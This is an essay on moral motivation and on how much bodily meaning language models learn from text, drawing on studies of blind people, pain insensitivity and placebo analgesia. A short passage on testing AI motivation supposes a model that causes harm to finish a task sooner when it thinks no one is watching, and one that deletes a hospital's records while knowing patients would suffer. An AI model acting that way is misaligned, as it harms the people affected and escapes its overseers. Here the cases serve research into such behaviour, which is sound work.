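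The test case is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. The con man would fit this description if he agreed that he was wronging his victims, explained exactly why, and asked what that had to do with him. Externalists accept that he sincerely judges his conduct to be wrong and is not moved by that judgement. Internalists usually reply that he doesn't really judge it to be wrong and is only reporting what other people call wrong. This reply risks making internalism true by definition, because nothing he said could count as a sincere moral judgement unless he was also motivated by it.

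Depression is a harder case for internalists. Bromwich (2013) lists depressed people, along with psychopaths, among the everyday examples that externalists use. A depressed father may still believe that he ought to play with his children but feel no inclination to. It would be strange to say that he no longer believes it. Many internalists therefore weaken their claim to say that moral judgements motivate people to the extent that they are rational or psychologically healthy. But on this weaker version, a judgement can exist without a motive.

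The philosopher Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for internalism. If a friend persuades a good person just before an election that she ought to vote for the other party, she will normally come to want to vote for it. Her motive follows her judgement. Externalists can explain this by saying that she already wanted to do whatever is right, and her friend only changed her mind about what that is. Smith thought this explanation made good people sound oddly detached, as if they cared directly about doing what is right and only indirectly about their children or the poor.

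### Feeling and reason

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A child can work out by reason that touching a hot stove will burn her, but she will keep away only if she doesn't want to be burned. Hume even claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

His view creates a puzzle, because the following three claims are all plausible and can't all be true:

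- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements motivate by themselves.
- Beliefs never motivate without a separate desire.

Externalists give up the claim that moral judgements motivate by themselves. They think such judgements motivate only people who have a relevant desire (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). Other philosophers reject Hume's claim about beliefs, and a third group denies that moral judgements are beliefs and considers them closer to feelings or desires. None of these positions refers to the body. Hume's argument supports the motivation claim only if desires depend on bodily feeling, which would need a further argument.

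In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz argues that to judge an act wrong is to have a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger when others do it and guilt when one does it oneself. He also follows William James in thinking that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. Together these views imply that a being with neither a body nor some substitute for bodily feeling could not make moral judgements. Both views are open to dispute. Guilt, for example, has no clear pattern of bodily changes, and someone who accepts that moral judgements depend on emotion may still think that emotion is more than the perception of one's body.

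In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role, arguing that moral judgement combines knowledge of rules with an emotional reaction to what they forbid. In one of his experiments, people thought it was wrong for a dinner guest to spit into his glass before drinking from it, even if the host had said it was allowed. They usually excused breaches of manners that were not disgusting if the host allowed them. On Nichols's account, a language model could have learned the rules without having the emotional reaction. It might then treat the rule against hurting people like a rule about which fork to use.

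Joshua May defends the opposite view in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), a summary of his book. He argues that reasoning fundamentally drives both moral judgement and moral motivation. Emotions often accompany moral judgements, but that doesn't show that emotions produce the judgements. For example, a woman may be angry about a fraud because she has worked out that it was unfair. In *Moral judgment and motivation* (2012), May replies to Hume that even if every action needs a desire, the desire might come after the moral belief. Someone may conclude that she ought to repay a loan and only then want to.

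In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen agrees with May that many psychological claims about emotion's influence on moral judgement are exaggerated, but he thinks most of the philosophical case for emotion survives. He also says May uses "inference" so broadly that it is unclear how reasoning leads to a moral conclusion. May's view is still the more hopeful one for a machine without a body, because it allows a motive to start from a conclusion. But it describes people who are already disposed to act on their conclusions, and developers would have to create that disposition in a model.

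### Two complaints about machines

People who say that a language model has never felt pain may go on to say that it doesn't know what pain is, or that nothing makes it care about pain. These two claims are different but easy to confuse. For example, Kadambi and colleagues' remark about models and hunger could mean that a model doesn't know what hunger is like, or that it has nothing to make it look for food. Harnad's arguments and Bender and Koller's are about meaning. Even if they succeeded completely, they would not show what would motivate a system that did understand, and a successful reply to them would not show that a model could be trusted.

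Internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate, offers one valid way to connect the two complaints. If this is right, a model that nothing motivates can't make sincere moral judgements. But it might still have moral concepts. The amoralist knows which acts other people consider wrong, and a model that knew as much could explain just as well as the amoralist why an act is cruel.

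The two problems also need different remedies. A model that misunderstands pain might need better data, images or sensors, though if Chalmers is right, only experiencing pain would give it the full concept. A model that understands pain but doesn't care about it needs training that changes what it does. Making it feel pain might not help, since a torturer knows what pain is like and inflicts it anyway.

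To find out whether a model understands pain, researchers can test it on cases its training is unlikely to have covered. They might ask whether a man who laughs while he grips his wrist is hurt, or whether a painful treatment is cruel if the patient asked for it. They can also look for internal states in the model that track pain, alter them, and check whether its answers change as expected. If the model's mistakes cluster where people draw on their own experience of pain, that would support the claim that understanding pain depends on having experienced it.

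Good answers are poor evidence of motivation, because the con man could give them too. Researchers could learn more by watching what a model does when acting on a value has a downside, for example when causing harm would let it finish its task sooner and it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Smith's argument suggests another test. Researchers could persuade a model that some practice is wrong and see whether it avoids the practice in later work without any new reward for doing so. The model would have to keep the conclusion in memory, because otherwise failing the test might only show that it had forgotten.

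A model that deletes a hospital's records may not have predicted that patients would suffer, or it may have predicted this and deleted them anyway. The deletion alone doesn't show which happened. To find out, researchers can describe the deletion to the model in a separate conversation and ask whether it would hurt anyone. If the model reliably answers yes but still deletes the records, teaching it more about what harm is will probably not help.

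## How much bodily meaning can be learned from text?

Researchers can give people and text-trained models the same questions to see whether the models go wrong mostly where people rely on bodily experience. People born blind offer a similar test, because they also have to learn about colour from what others say.

### What people born blind know about colour

Experiments by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University suggest that blind people can understand how colour works without knowing the colours of particular objects. In one experiment, every sighted participant said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did. Yet blind people understood as well as sighted people that two bananas probably share a colour. They also knew that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, since colour matters to a stop sign's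 function. These results are almost the opposite of what we would expect from an old view, going back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. Bedny described this view to the National Eye Institute (2021) as a common intuition.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, one with a reason to be colourful, such as a fairy tale book, and one without, such as an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to the objects with a reason to be colourful, by about the same margin. A typical sighted participant's answers correlated at 0.72 with the average of a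 separate sighted group (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), compared with 0.59 for a typical blind participant.

Participants' explanations differed more than their answers. One sighted participant mentioned the fairy tale books at home. A blind participant said that such books are meant for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". A person can reason this way about an object no one has described to her, which may be why blind people do better on questions whose answers can be reasoned out than on facts such as the color of a banana.

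Blind people's knowledge of how things look does have gaps. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared what 20 blind people and two sighted groups knew about how animals look. Both blind and sighted people judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes another experiment, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

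So language and inference can supply most of what people know about colour, apart from what red looks like. This is only partly encouraging for language models, because blind people lack one sense but have still touched, smelled and tasted things, and have been hungry and hurt. A model trained on text has no body or senses.

Hauptman and colleagues therefore gave the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that took only text. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants, slightly below the correlation between the two groups. When asked why an instruction manual would have few colours, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen". It had never seen a manual, so the phrase must have come from people who had. A model's account of its experience is therefore poor evidence of what it has experienced.

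### Rating words by sense and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In the first, 829 people rated words on scales that don't mention the senses or movement, such as how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including interoception, and through moving five parts of the body. For the word "flower", they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it and by moving the torso.

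The four models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no body and couldn't experience anything, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. The study therefore measures what the models have learned about human experience, which is what matters for the claim that understanding needs a body.

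People disagree with one another about such ratings, so it would be unfair to expect a model to agree perfectly with anyone. For each model on each scale, Xu and colleagues asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

| What the scales ask about | Scales | Comparisons (four models) | No detectable shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement | 7 | 28 | 16 |
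| Senses | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 5 | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and movement, and it had no detectable shortfall on any of the seven other scales. The decline down the table is probably not a statistical accident. Xu and colleagues found more shortfalls on the senses and movement even though they had far fewer pairs of people to compare there, which should have made shortfalls harder to detect.

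On the scale for good and bad, which is the closest to values, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings. The model had learned from text alone before post-training, so text evidently contains plenty of information about what people welcome and what they dread. Movement was the hardest to rate as people do. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom write about their movements, or because knowledge of movement depends more on actually moving.

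The same study also tested whether learning from images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. If images made the difference, the newer models should have improved most on the scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy a thing is to picture, and least on taste. The results roughly fit this pattern. A scale's link with vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch improved too, perhaps because a model can learn something about how a petal feels from a picture of it.

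But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training images, and one of its largest gains is hard to explain by images. On interoception, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by 1.84 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.11. Photographs don't show what hunger feels like, so something else about GPT-4, such as its size or its larger supply of text, probably helped.

All four models date from 2023, and newer ones do much better on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 more recent models a similar task with 751 nouns and 14 scales. On the sensory scales, such as colour and taste, the leading models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89. Scores depended heavily on model size. The smaller version of Llama 3.1, a text-only model, scored −0.16 on these scales, and the larger version scored 0.73. Vision made no clear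 difference. The study included two pairs of similar Qwen models, and in both pairs the model without vision gave more humanlike ratings, though the paired models may have differed in other ways.

The models remained weak on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with people at only 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. This result comes from a single scale, so it is little help in identifying which kinds of movement the models misjudge.

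Fine-tuning can also narrow the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of a couple of thousand words and tested it on others. They measured how closely the model's similarities between words matched people's across all the senses and movements together, and the match rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Before training, for example, the model gave "shouter" much the same rating on every scale. Afterwards it rated the word high for hearing and mouth movements, as people do. Training on Dutch ratings improved its English ratings too.

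The model learned from ratings given by people with senses but acquired none itself, so a learner can gain this knowledge without a body if it comes from someone who has one. However, when Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory material written as questions and answers, its ratings barely improved. Much of what the successful training taught may have been how to use the rating scale.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

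Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models bring up without a rating scale to specify the topic, using an experiment that psychologists had already run on people. Participants see an abstract word such as "justice" and write down the first four things that come to mind. The example in the instructions is "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

Each of these answers illustrates a category. A hug is something a person can see and feel, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and "sun" is only a verbal association. Chlapanis and colleagues counted how often each category came up for each of 293 words. They then measured whether the words that led people to mention emotions, for example, also led a model to mention them. Two groups of people would agree almost perfectly, with an estimated correlation of 0.97, while the best of the 21 models reached 0.38.

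| | Inner states and emotion | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

About a third of what people wrote concerned feelings, motives and other inner states. The leading models mentioned these less than half as often and gave associated words instead. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though different companies made them.

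Chlapanis and colleagues tested several obvious doubts about this result. They asked for twelve answers instead of four, in case feelings came later in the list, but inner states still made up only about half the human share or less. In case the models were trying to be correct rather than spontaneous, they also told them to write what an ordinary person would think of. This brought Claude's and Gemini's answers a little closer to people's but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. The models had no personal experiences of the thing to recall, and unsurprisingly, telling them to recall some made all three answer less like people.

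The original words were German and the models received English translations, which may have lowered agreement somewhat. But a second experiment with other words and categories gave nearly the same result, with a best score of 0.37 against 0.92 for people. For concrete words the best model reached only 0.53, also against 0.92, so models list different things from people even when the word names an ordinary object. Chlapanis and colleagues' claim that the gap is specific to abstract words therefore seems too strong.

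### Knowing on request and using unprompted

When the same models rated words on named scales, including emotion and morality, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, a smaller gap than in the listing task. The choice of words doesn't explain the difference, because on 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing.

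A rating question names a feature, so the model only has to judge how strongly it applies. When a model is asked to list four things about a word, it has to choose from everything it could write, and a feeling appears only if the model picks it over other features. Nearly every manager who is asked whether losing a job is distressing will say yes, but some of them will write a redundancy plan that never mentions it. Similarly, the blind people who didn't sort vegetables by colour had the information to do so, since they could name the colour of a tomato.

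This matters for values because people seldom ask an assistant to rate emotion on a scale. Someone who asks for help with a blunt letter to her sister may need the model to consider the sister's feelings without being prompted. The listing experiment doesn't show that models overlook feelings in such a task, because listing four words about "justice" is very different from helping with a letter to a real person. The letter supplies a situation and a purpose, and either might lead the model to consider the sister's feelings.

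Chlapanis and colleagues then examined the internal activity of two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. Some features were more active for words that people had rated as emotional, and others for words rated as social or sensory. For several scales, the best feature matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did.

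Such a match could be a coincidence that has no effect on what the model writes. To test this, researchers held one feature at a high level in the smaller model as it repeated the listing task. Raising the feature for inner states increased the share of inner-state answers by 9.4 percentage points, and raising the social feature increased the share of social answers by 14.7 points. So the model has features that track these subjects and can change its answers, though it normally uses them less than people would.

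This doesn't close the gap. The intervention turns a feature up for every word, while people think of emotion only for some words. Some features also responded to words outside their labeled category. Chlapanis and colleagues treat this part of their work as exploratory, which seems right because they tested only two models from one family.

### Where people feel beauty

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, tested bodily feeling more directly. They used 347 photographs that 511 people had already rated for beauty. For each photograph, people had also chosen the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and had clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt something. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions.

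The models judged beauty well. They gave scores about 1.3 points higher than people did on a nine-point scale, but their average was still closer to the human average than a typical individual's score was. They also linked most of the same emotions to beauty as people did, associating beautiful pictures with joy and satisfaction, and ugly ones with disgust and disappointment. Awe was one exception, because the models tied it closely to beauty and people did not. Abe and colleagues suggest that people's awe included some fear, while the models may have followed what writers on aesthetics say about awe.

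People and models gave quite different answers about the body. People felt more in the upper abdomen the more beautiful they found a picture, and no other part of the body showed a clear link with beauty. None of the models reproduced this pattern, and several reported less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures. For exciting pictures, people reported more sensation only in the lower abdomen, while the models often reported more all over the body.

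Abe and colleagues think that interoception may be especially hard to learn from language. A father can look at a tomato and correct his daughter when she calls it green, but he can't check what she feels in her stomach. People also differ in how well they notice such feelings and put them into words. This fits the findings on blindness. A blind person can work out why a fairy tale book is colourful, but there is no obvious reason why people should feel beauty in the upper abdomen rather than the chest. Most sighted, healthy adults probably couldn't have stated this pattern, even though it came from their own answers, so few people are likely to have written it down.

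The comparison has weaknesses. People clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Post-training may also have distorted the models' answers. Abe and colleagues point out that one principle Anthropic used for earlier Claude models favoured the reply "least likely to imply that you have a body". But post-training can't fully explain why the models' answers differed from people's, because the models did report bodily sensations, in strong and regular patterns that didn't match the human ones.

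### Concepts or reporting habits?

The same doubt applies to all of these tasks, because a model's ratings and lists are text it writes, and companies work hard to shape what models write. A model that has learned to give careful, informative answers might list associated words for "justice" even if its concept of justice is much like a person's.

One way around this is to study base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, and to read their internal states instead of their answers. A different team, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), did both in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal state just before it produced the word "moon". They took this state to be the model's concept of the moon, and collected such states for many everyday objects.

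These states predicted many human judgements, such as how people rank animals by speed or size. Across 52 such rankings, the median correlation with people was 0.82. The states also helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, though the model had only processed text. This is strong evidence that predicting language can produce much of the structure of human concepts. On one account of meaning, that structure is most of what a concept is, but those who think symbols need a connection to the world will say a concept requires more.

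Their results also show a limit that post-training can't explain, because these were base models, which no company had taught to play down their senses. In one test, people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The model's internal states predicted 52 per cent of their choices. Because people disagreed with each other, the best possible score was about 68 per cent. The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture. But the researchers studied objects and left abstract concepts such as justice for later work.

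Chlapanis and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions on abstract words, using the same format for both. The base models were closer to people, at 0.41 against 0.37 for one pair and 0.45 against 0.36 for the other, and they mentioned inner states more often. Post-training therefore seems to cause part of the gap between models and people, although the worked examples that base models need may have influenced their answers. The base models were still far below 0.97 and produced far too many verbal associations.

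GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in these studies, already have stronger successors. Those successors may well give sensory ratings closer to those of humans, since larger models came closer than smaller ones in most of the model families that Chlapanis and colleagues tested. There is less reason to expect improvement in free listing, because Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, got the best score on that task, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

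## Must people feel pain to care about the pain of others?

People born blind can learn a great deal about colour from what others say. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, have never felt physical pain, so they make it possible to test what can be learned about pain in the same way. *Abstractions* (2006), a profile in *Nature*, reports that the geneticist Geoffrey Woods and his team traced the condition in six people from northern Pakistan to mutations in a gene called SCN9A. The gene carries the instructions for a sodium channel, a pore that nerve cells need to fire. Without a working channel, the nerves that detect injury can't pass their signal on. In another form of the condition, a mutation in the gene NTRK1 keeps these nerves from surviving, and the person also can't sweat.

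Never feeling pain is dangerous. Children born without the ability to feel pain often bite their tongues and mouths, and many die early because their injuries become infected, according to 1Cademy's *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*. In *Pain suffering and the self*, Gerrans (2024) quotes a medical report about a woman who often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed she was hurt. We would expect such injuries if pain teaches people what to avoid.

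If people care about others' pain because they have felt pain themselves, patients born unable to feel pain should care much less than other people do. In Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, a man born with this condition grows up to be a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. The "mirror-matching" theory of empathy, which holds that people who see someone hurt simulate the injury using the brain circuits for their own pain, leads to a similar prediction. Someone who has never felt pain would be unable to simulate it in this way.

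### Danziger's patients

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested the prediction in *Is pain the price of empathy?* by comparing how 12 patients and a large control group judged other people's pain. The patients didn't wince or pull away when the researchers gave them prolonged pinpricks, pinched them hard or touched them with something at 50 degrees.

When the patients read about painful situations, their ratings were no different from other people's. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives two of the items, a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients were also about as ready as other people to see pain in a face. They differed on video clips of real accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips showed no faces, and nobody cried out. On average, the patients thought these accidents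 hurt less than other people did, disagreed more with one another, and found the clips less upsetting.

Their difficulty was specific to injuries they had neither heard described nor could judge from a grimace. Anyone who grows up among other people hears what the dentist's drill is like, and a grimace is easy to read. A fall on a treadmill offers neither cue, but most viewers can draw on falls of their own. The clips therefore give some support to the understanding claim, since having felt pain seems to help people judge how much an unfamiliar injury hurts.

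The results gave much less support to the prediction about caring. The patients scored the same as the comparison group on a questionnaire about how strongly they share other people's feelings. Patients with higher scores also saw more pain in the faces and the accidents, but the comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues concluded that a patient with enough empathy can make up for the missing experience, while one with less may greatly underestimate what others suffer. That is plausible, but with 12 people a correlation has to be above about 0.57 to be statistically significant, and studies this small tend to exaggerate the links they find. The questionnaire also depends on people describing themselves accurately.

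### What the brain scans added

Much of the evidence for mirror matching comes from brain scans. In an experiment that Gerrans describes, Tania Singer and her collaborators scanned women while their partners received a mild electric shock, and again while the women received one themselves. Two regions, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, were active both times. If this shared activity comes from the observer's own pain system, people who have never felt pain should show less of it.

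In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people. *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, a summary from the European Commission's CORDIS, describes two experiments in which participants imagined how the person in a picture felt. One used pictures of body parts in painful situations, and the other used pictures of faces in pain. The patients' insula and cingulate responded normally, although the researchers had expected weaker responses.

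Danziger's team suggested that these regions may respond to how distressing a scene is (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). The same regions are active in grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those experiences. In healthy people, more activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal, but in the patients it didn't. Higher empathy scores went with stronger responses in midline brain areas that people use to take someone else's perspective, but only in the patients. The patients seem to have reached a similar response by thinking harder about the other person.

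But normal brain activity is weak evidence of normal feeling. Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, discusses an experiment in which two people who couldn't feel pain received stimuli that would hurt anyone else. They showed normal activity across the whole "pain matrix", the set of regions that usually respond to pain. If those regions can be active in someone who feels no pain, their activity can't establish that a person watching an accident shares the victim's pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the further possibility that the patients' brains developed differently because they had never felt pain. The hypnosis study found that dulling people's own pain with hypnosis weakened their brains' response to pain in others.

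Marco Loggia, a pain researcher, commented on Danziger's scans in an article that Psychology of Pain (2009) reposted. He pointed out that ordinary people face a smaller version of the same problem when they empathize with pain they have never felt. "How can humans empathize with a dog that hurt its tail?" he asked, and how can a man understand menstrual pain? People manage it somehow, but a man can compare menstrual pain with other pains he has felt, which Danziger's patients could not do.

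### Pain without concern

Pain asymbolia is the opposite case. After damage to the insula, usually towards the back, a few patients report pain, sometimes intense, but don't mind it or try to avoid it. Gerrans cites a report on six such patients. None pulled away from painful stimuli or flinched at threatening gestures, five didn't react to spoken threats, and they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. In an earlier case, Schilder and Stengel pricked, pinched and struck a woman who never tried to get away.

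The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such cases to show that pain has separable parts, including the sensation and the unpleasantness that makes the sensation matter. On his reading, the patients still have the sensation but have lost the unpleasantness. Colin Klein, another philosopher, thinks the loss is more general and that the patients no longer experience the pain as their own concern. He compares asymbolia to depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves. One person with that condition reported that a pain felt "as if it were somebody else's".

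People with asymbolia also fail to react to threats, which seems to favour Klein, because a threat involves no painful sensation that could have lost its unpleasantness. Klein also points to patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain. Pain no longer troubled them, yet they still flinched from it, sometimes more than before, so losing the distress can't by itself explain why people with asymbolia don't pull away. Gerrans accepts much of this but thinks Klein's account has its own difficulty, because researchers usually link both distress and depersonalization to the front of the insula, while the damage in asymbolia is at the back.

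Either way, a person can feel a burn on her own hand and not care about it. So having felt burns can't be enough to make her care about someone else's. These reports describe how the patients respond to their own pain, so they don't show whether the same patients would be upset to see a child get burned.

### Dulling pain in ordinary people

Patients like these are rare, and their brains may be unusual in other ways. Researchers can avoid both problems by reducing pain temporarily in healthy people and checking whether their empathy falls too.

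Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, convinced 49 people that a placebo pill was a powerful painkiller and compared them with 53 who had no such treatment. Everyone received painful shocks and watched another person in the scanner room receive them. The placebo group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other group did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower, although the researchers had told them that this person's pain was unchanged. They found watching that pain less unpleasant, too.

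In a second experiment, 50 people took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural opioids. In the people who took naltrexone, the fake painkiller no longer reduced their own pain or their empathy. Rütgen and colleagues concluded that empathy for pain might be grounded in people's own experience of pain.

That conclusion now looks less secure. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) repeated the placebo procedure with 90 people, with predictions published in advance. The pill again reduced people's own pain, but the differences in empathy were tiny, between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, and not statistically significant. The study came from the same laboratory in Vienna and used a very similar set-up, but it wasn't a direct replication because the session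 focused on a different task. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) also found no effect on empathy specific to the treated part of the body.

The other task in the 2022 experiment is more relevant to the motivation claim because it measured what people did. Another person was apparently about to receive six shocks, and participants could spare that person between one and five of them by squeezing a handgrip hard. The placebo group helped less often than everyone else when the effort would prevent only one shock, but about as often when it would prevent more. They also squeezed slightly less hard, with an average force of 0.43 against 0.44. So reducing people's own pain had little effect on their willingness to help, and no detectable effect when helping would do the most good.

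Another problem with a fake painkiller is that people know what it is supposed to do, and someone who expects to feel less may rate everything lower. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, therefore gave 35 people naltrexone without a placebo painkiller and told them it would improve the brain scans. They expected the drug to increase both pain and empathy. Instead, the shocks hurt less, and people were less upset when someone else was shocked. Their estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not change significantly, and neither did their tolerance of icy water. Pain and distress fell together, which gives the theory some support, but not much, since the researchers had predicted the opposite direction. They also acknowledge that the earlier placebo findings all come from their own laboratory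 and still need independent replication.

Experiments with paracetamol, a real painkiller, point to the same conclusion. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski and two colleagues tested 80 students and then another 114, giving them either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo drink before they read about people cutting a finger or losing a father. Both times, the students who took paracetamol were less distressed by the stories. For physical injuries, their distress was about half a point lower on a five-point scale. In the first experiment but not the second, they also thought the people in the stories were in less pain.

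In *A Social Analgesic?*, the same team (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) later found that the drug also reduces positive empathy, which is pleasure at other people's good fortune. Ohio University's *OHIO study* (2019) reports that the students still recognised how pleased the other person was but shared less of the pleasure. The effect is therefore hard to attribute to pain in particular, because a drug that slightly blunted all feeling would produce the same results. The finding also fits the distinction between understanding and being moved, since the drug mostly left understanding alone and made people less moved.

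These experiments can seem to contradict Danziger's, because a pill that dulls pain makes people less empathetic, yet people who have never felt pain score normally. One explanation is that the patients have had a lifetime to find another way to empathize, just as a blind person learns to move around a kitchen where a sighted person would be clumsy in the dark. Ordinary people may rely partly on their own pain when they respond to someone else's, even if there are other ways to do it.

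### How far the patients can take the argument

Danziger's results are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can care about pain without having felt it. He tested only about a dozen people in each study, but a single clear case would refute that claim. The small samples are a bigger problem for estimating how common normal empathy is among patients who have never felt pain, or how their empathy compares with other people's on average.

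Caring about the pain of others may still require feeling of some kind. The patients lacked physical pain, but they could be frightened, lonely or bereaved, and they knew what it is like to want something to stop. Someone who has lost a parent has a good idea of what it is to suffer, even if she has never had a toothache. Some patients may also feel some physical pain. The encyclopedia entry *Congenital insensitivity to pain* mentions a 2019 paper arguing that they might still feel kinds of pain that don't begin with the nerves that detect injury.

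Danziger's patients also grew up among people who feel pain. A boy with the condition sees his sister cry when she falls, and his parents tell him off for hitting her because it hurts. He learns from them which injuries are bad, but he also already loves his sister and wants his parents' approval. A language model gets much of the same information from text, but these patients' cases don't show whether the information would have made them care without that love and wish for approval.

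Danziger's two studies asked patients how much an injury hurts and how they respond to other people's feelings, but didn't ask them to judge whether causing the injury is wrong. The accident clips suggest that a patient's moral judgements could differ from other people's even if he cares about others as much as they do. If he thinks a fall on a treadmill barely hurts, he may see little wrong with tripping someone as a joke. Researchers could test this by telling him how much the fall hurt and asking him again. If he then condemned the joke as strongly as other people do, his first answer would have come from underestimating the pain rather than from thinking that pain doesn't matter.

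## What do alexithymia and psychopathy show about feeling and morality?

Danziger's patients had never felt a burn, but they could be frightened or sad and presumably knew when they were. People with alexithymia have trouble identifying their emotions. Before his mother's funeral, a man with severe alexithymia may notice that his chest is tight and his hands are cold but not know whether he is sad, anxious or getting the flu. If people judge right and wrong partly by consulting their feelings, he should sometimes judge differently from others.

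People with psychopathy feel little guilt, and other people's distress seems to trouble them less, yet many can explain why an act is wrong. Philosophers treat them as possible real-life amoralists. They are also the obvious human comparison for a machine that discusses ethics fluently and may feel nothing.

### Alexithymia and the body

Most researchers measure alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. People rate how well 20 statements, such as "I am often confused about what emotion I am feeling", describe them. Totals run from 20 to 100, and 61 or more counts as alexithymia. Fewer than one person in ten has it, but about half of autistic people do, according to *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015). The scale is awkward because it relies on people who don't understand their feelings to report how well they understand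 them.

Some researchers think alexithymia is a general failure of interoception. In their view, a woman who can't properly sense her racing heart will find it hard to tell that she is afraid. *The Specificity of the Link Between Alexithymia, Interoception, and Imitation* lists evidence for this, including findings that people with alexithymia often fail to recognise tiredness, hunger and temperature. If these researchers are right, alexithymia shows what happens to moral judgement when bodily signals are unclear.

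The evidence linking alexithymia to people's sense of their bodies is weak when researchers test that sense instead of asking about it. In the usual test, people sit still and count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. *How Does Heartbeat Counting Task Performance Relate to Theoretically-Relevant Mental Health Outcomes?* (Desmedt, Van Den Houte and colleagues, 2022) combined 23 comparisons between this test and alexithymia and found an average correlation of −0.01. Dolan (2026) reports in *Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression* that a newer analysis of 78 experiments also found no link.

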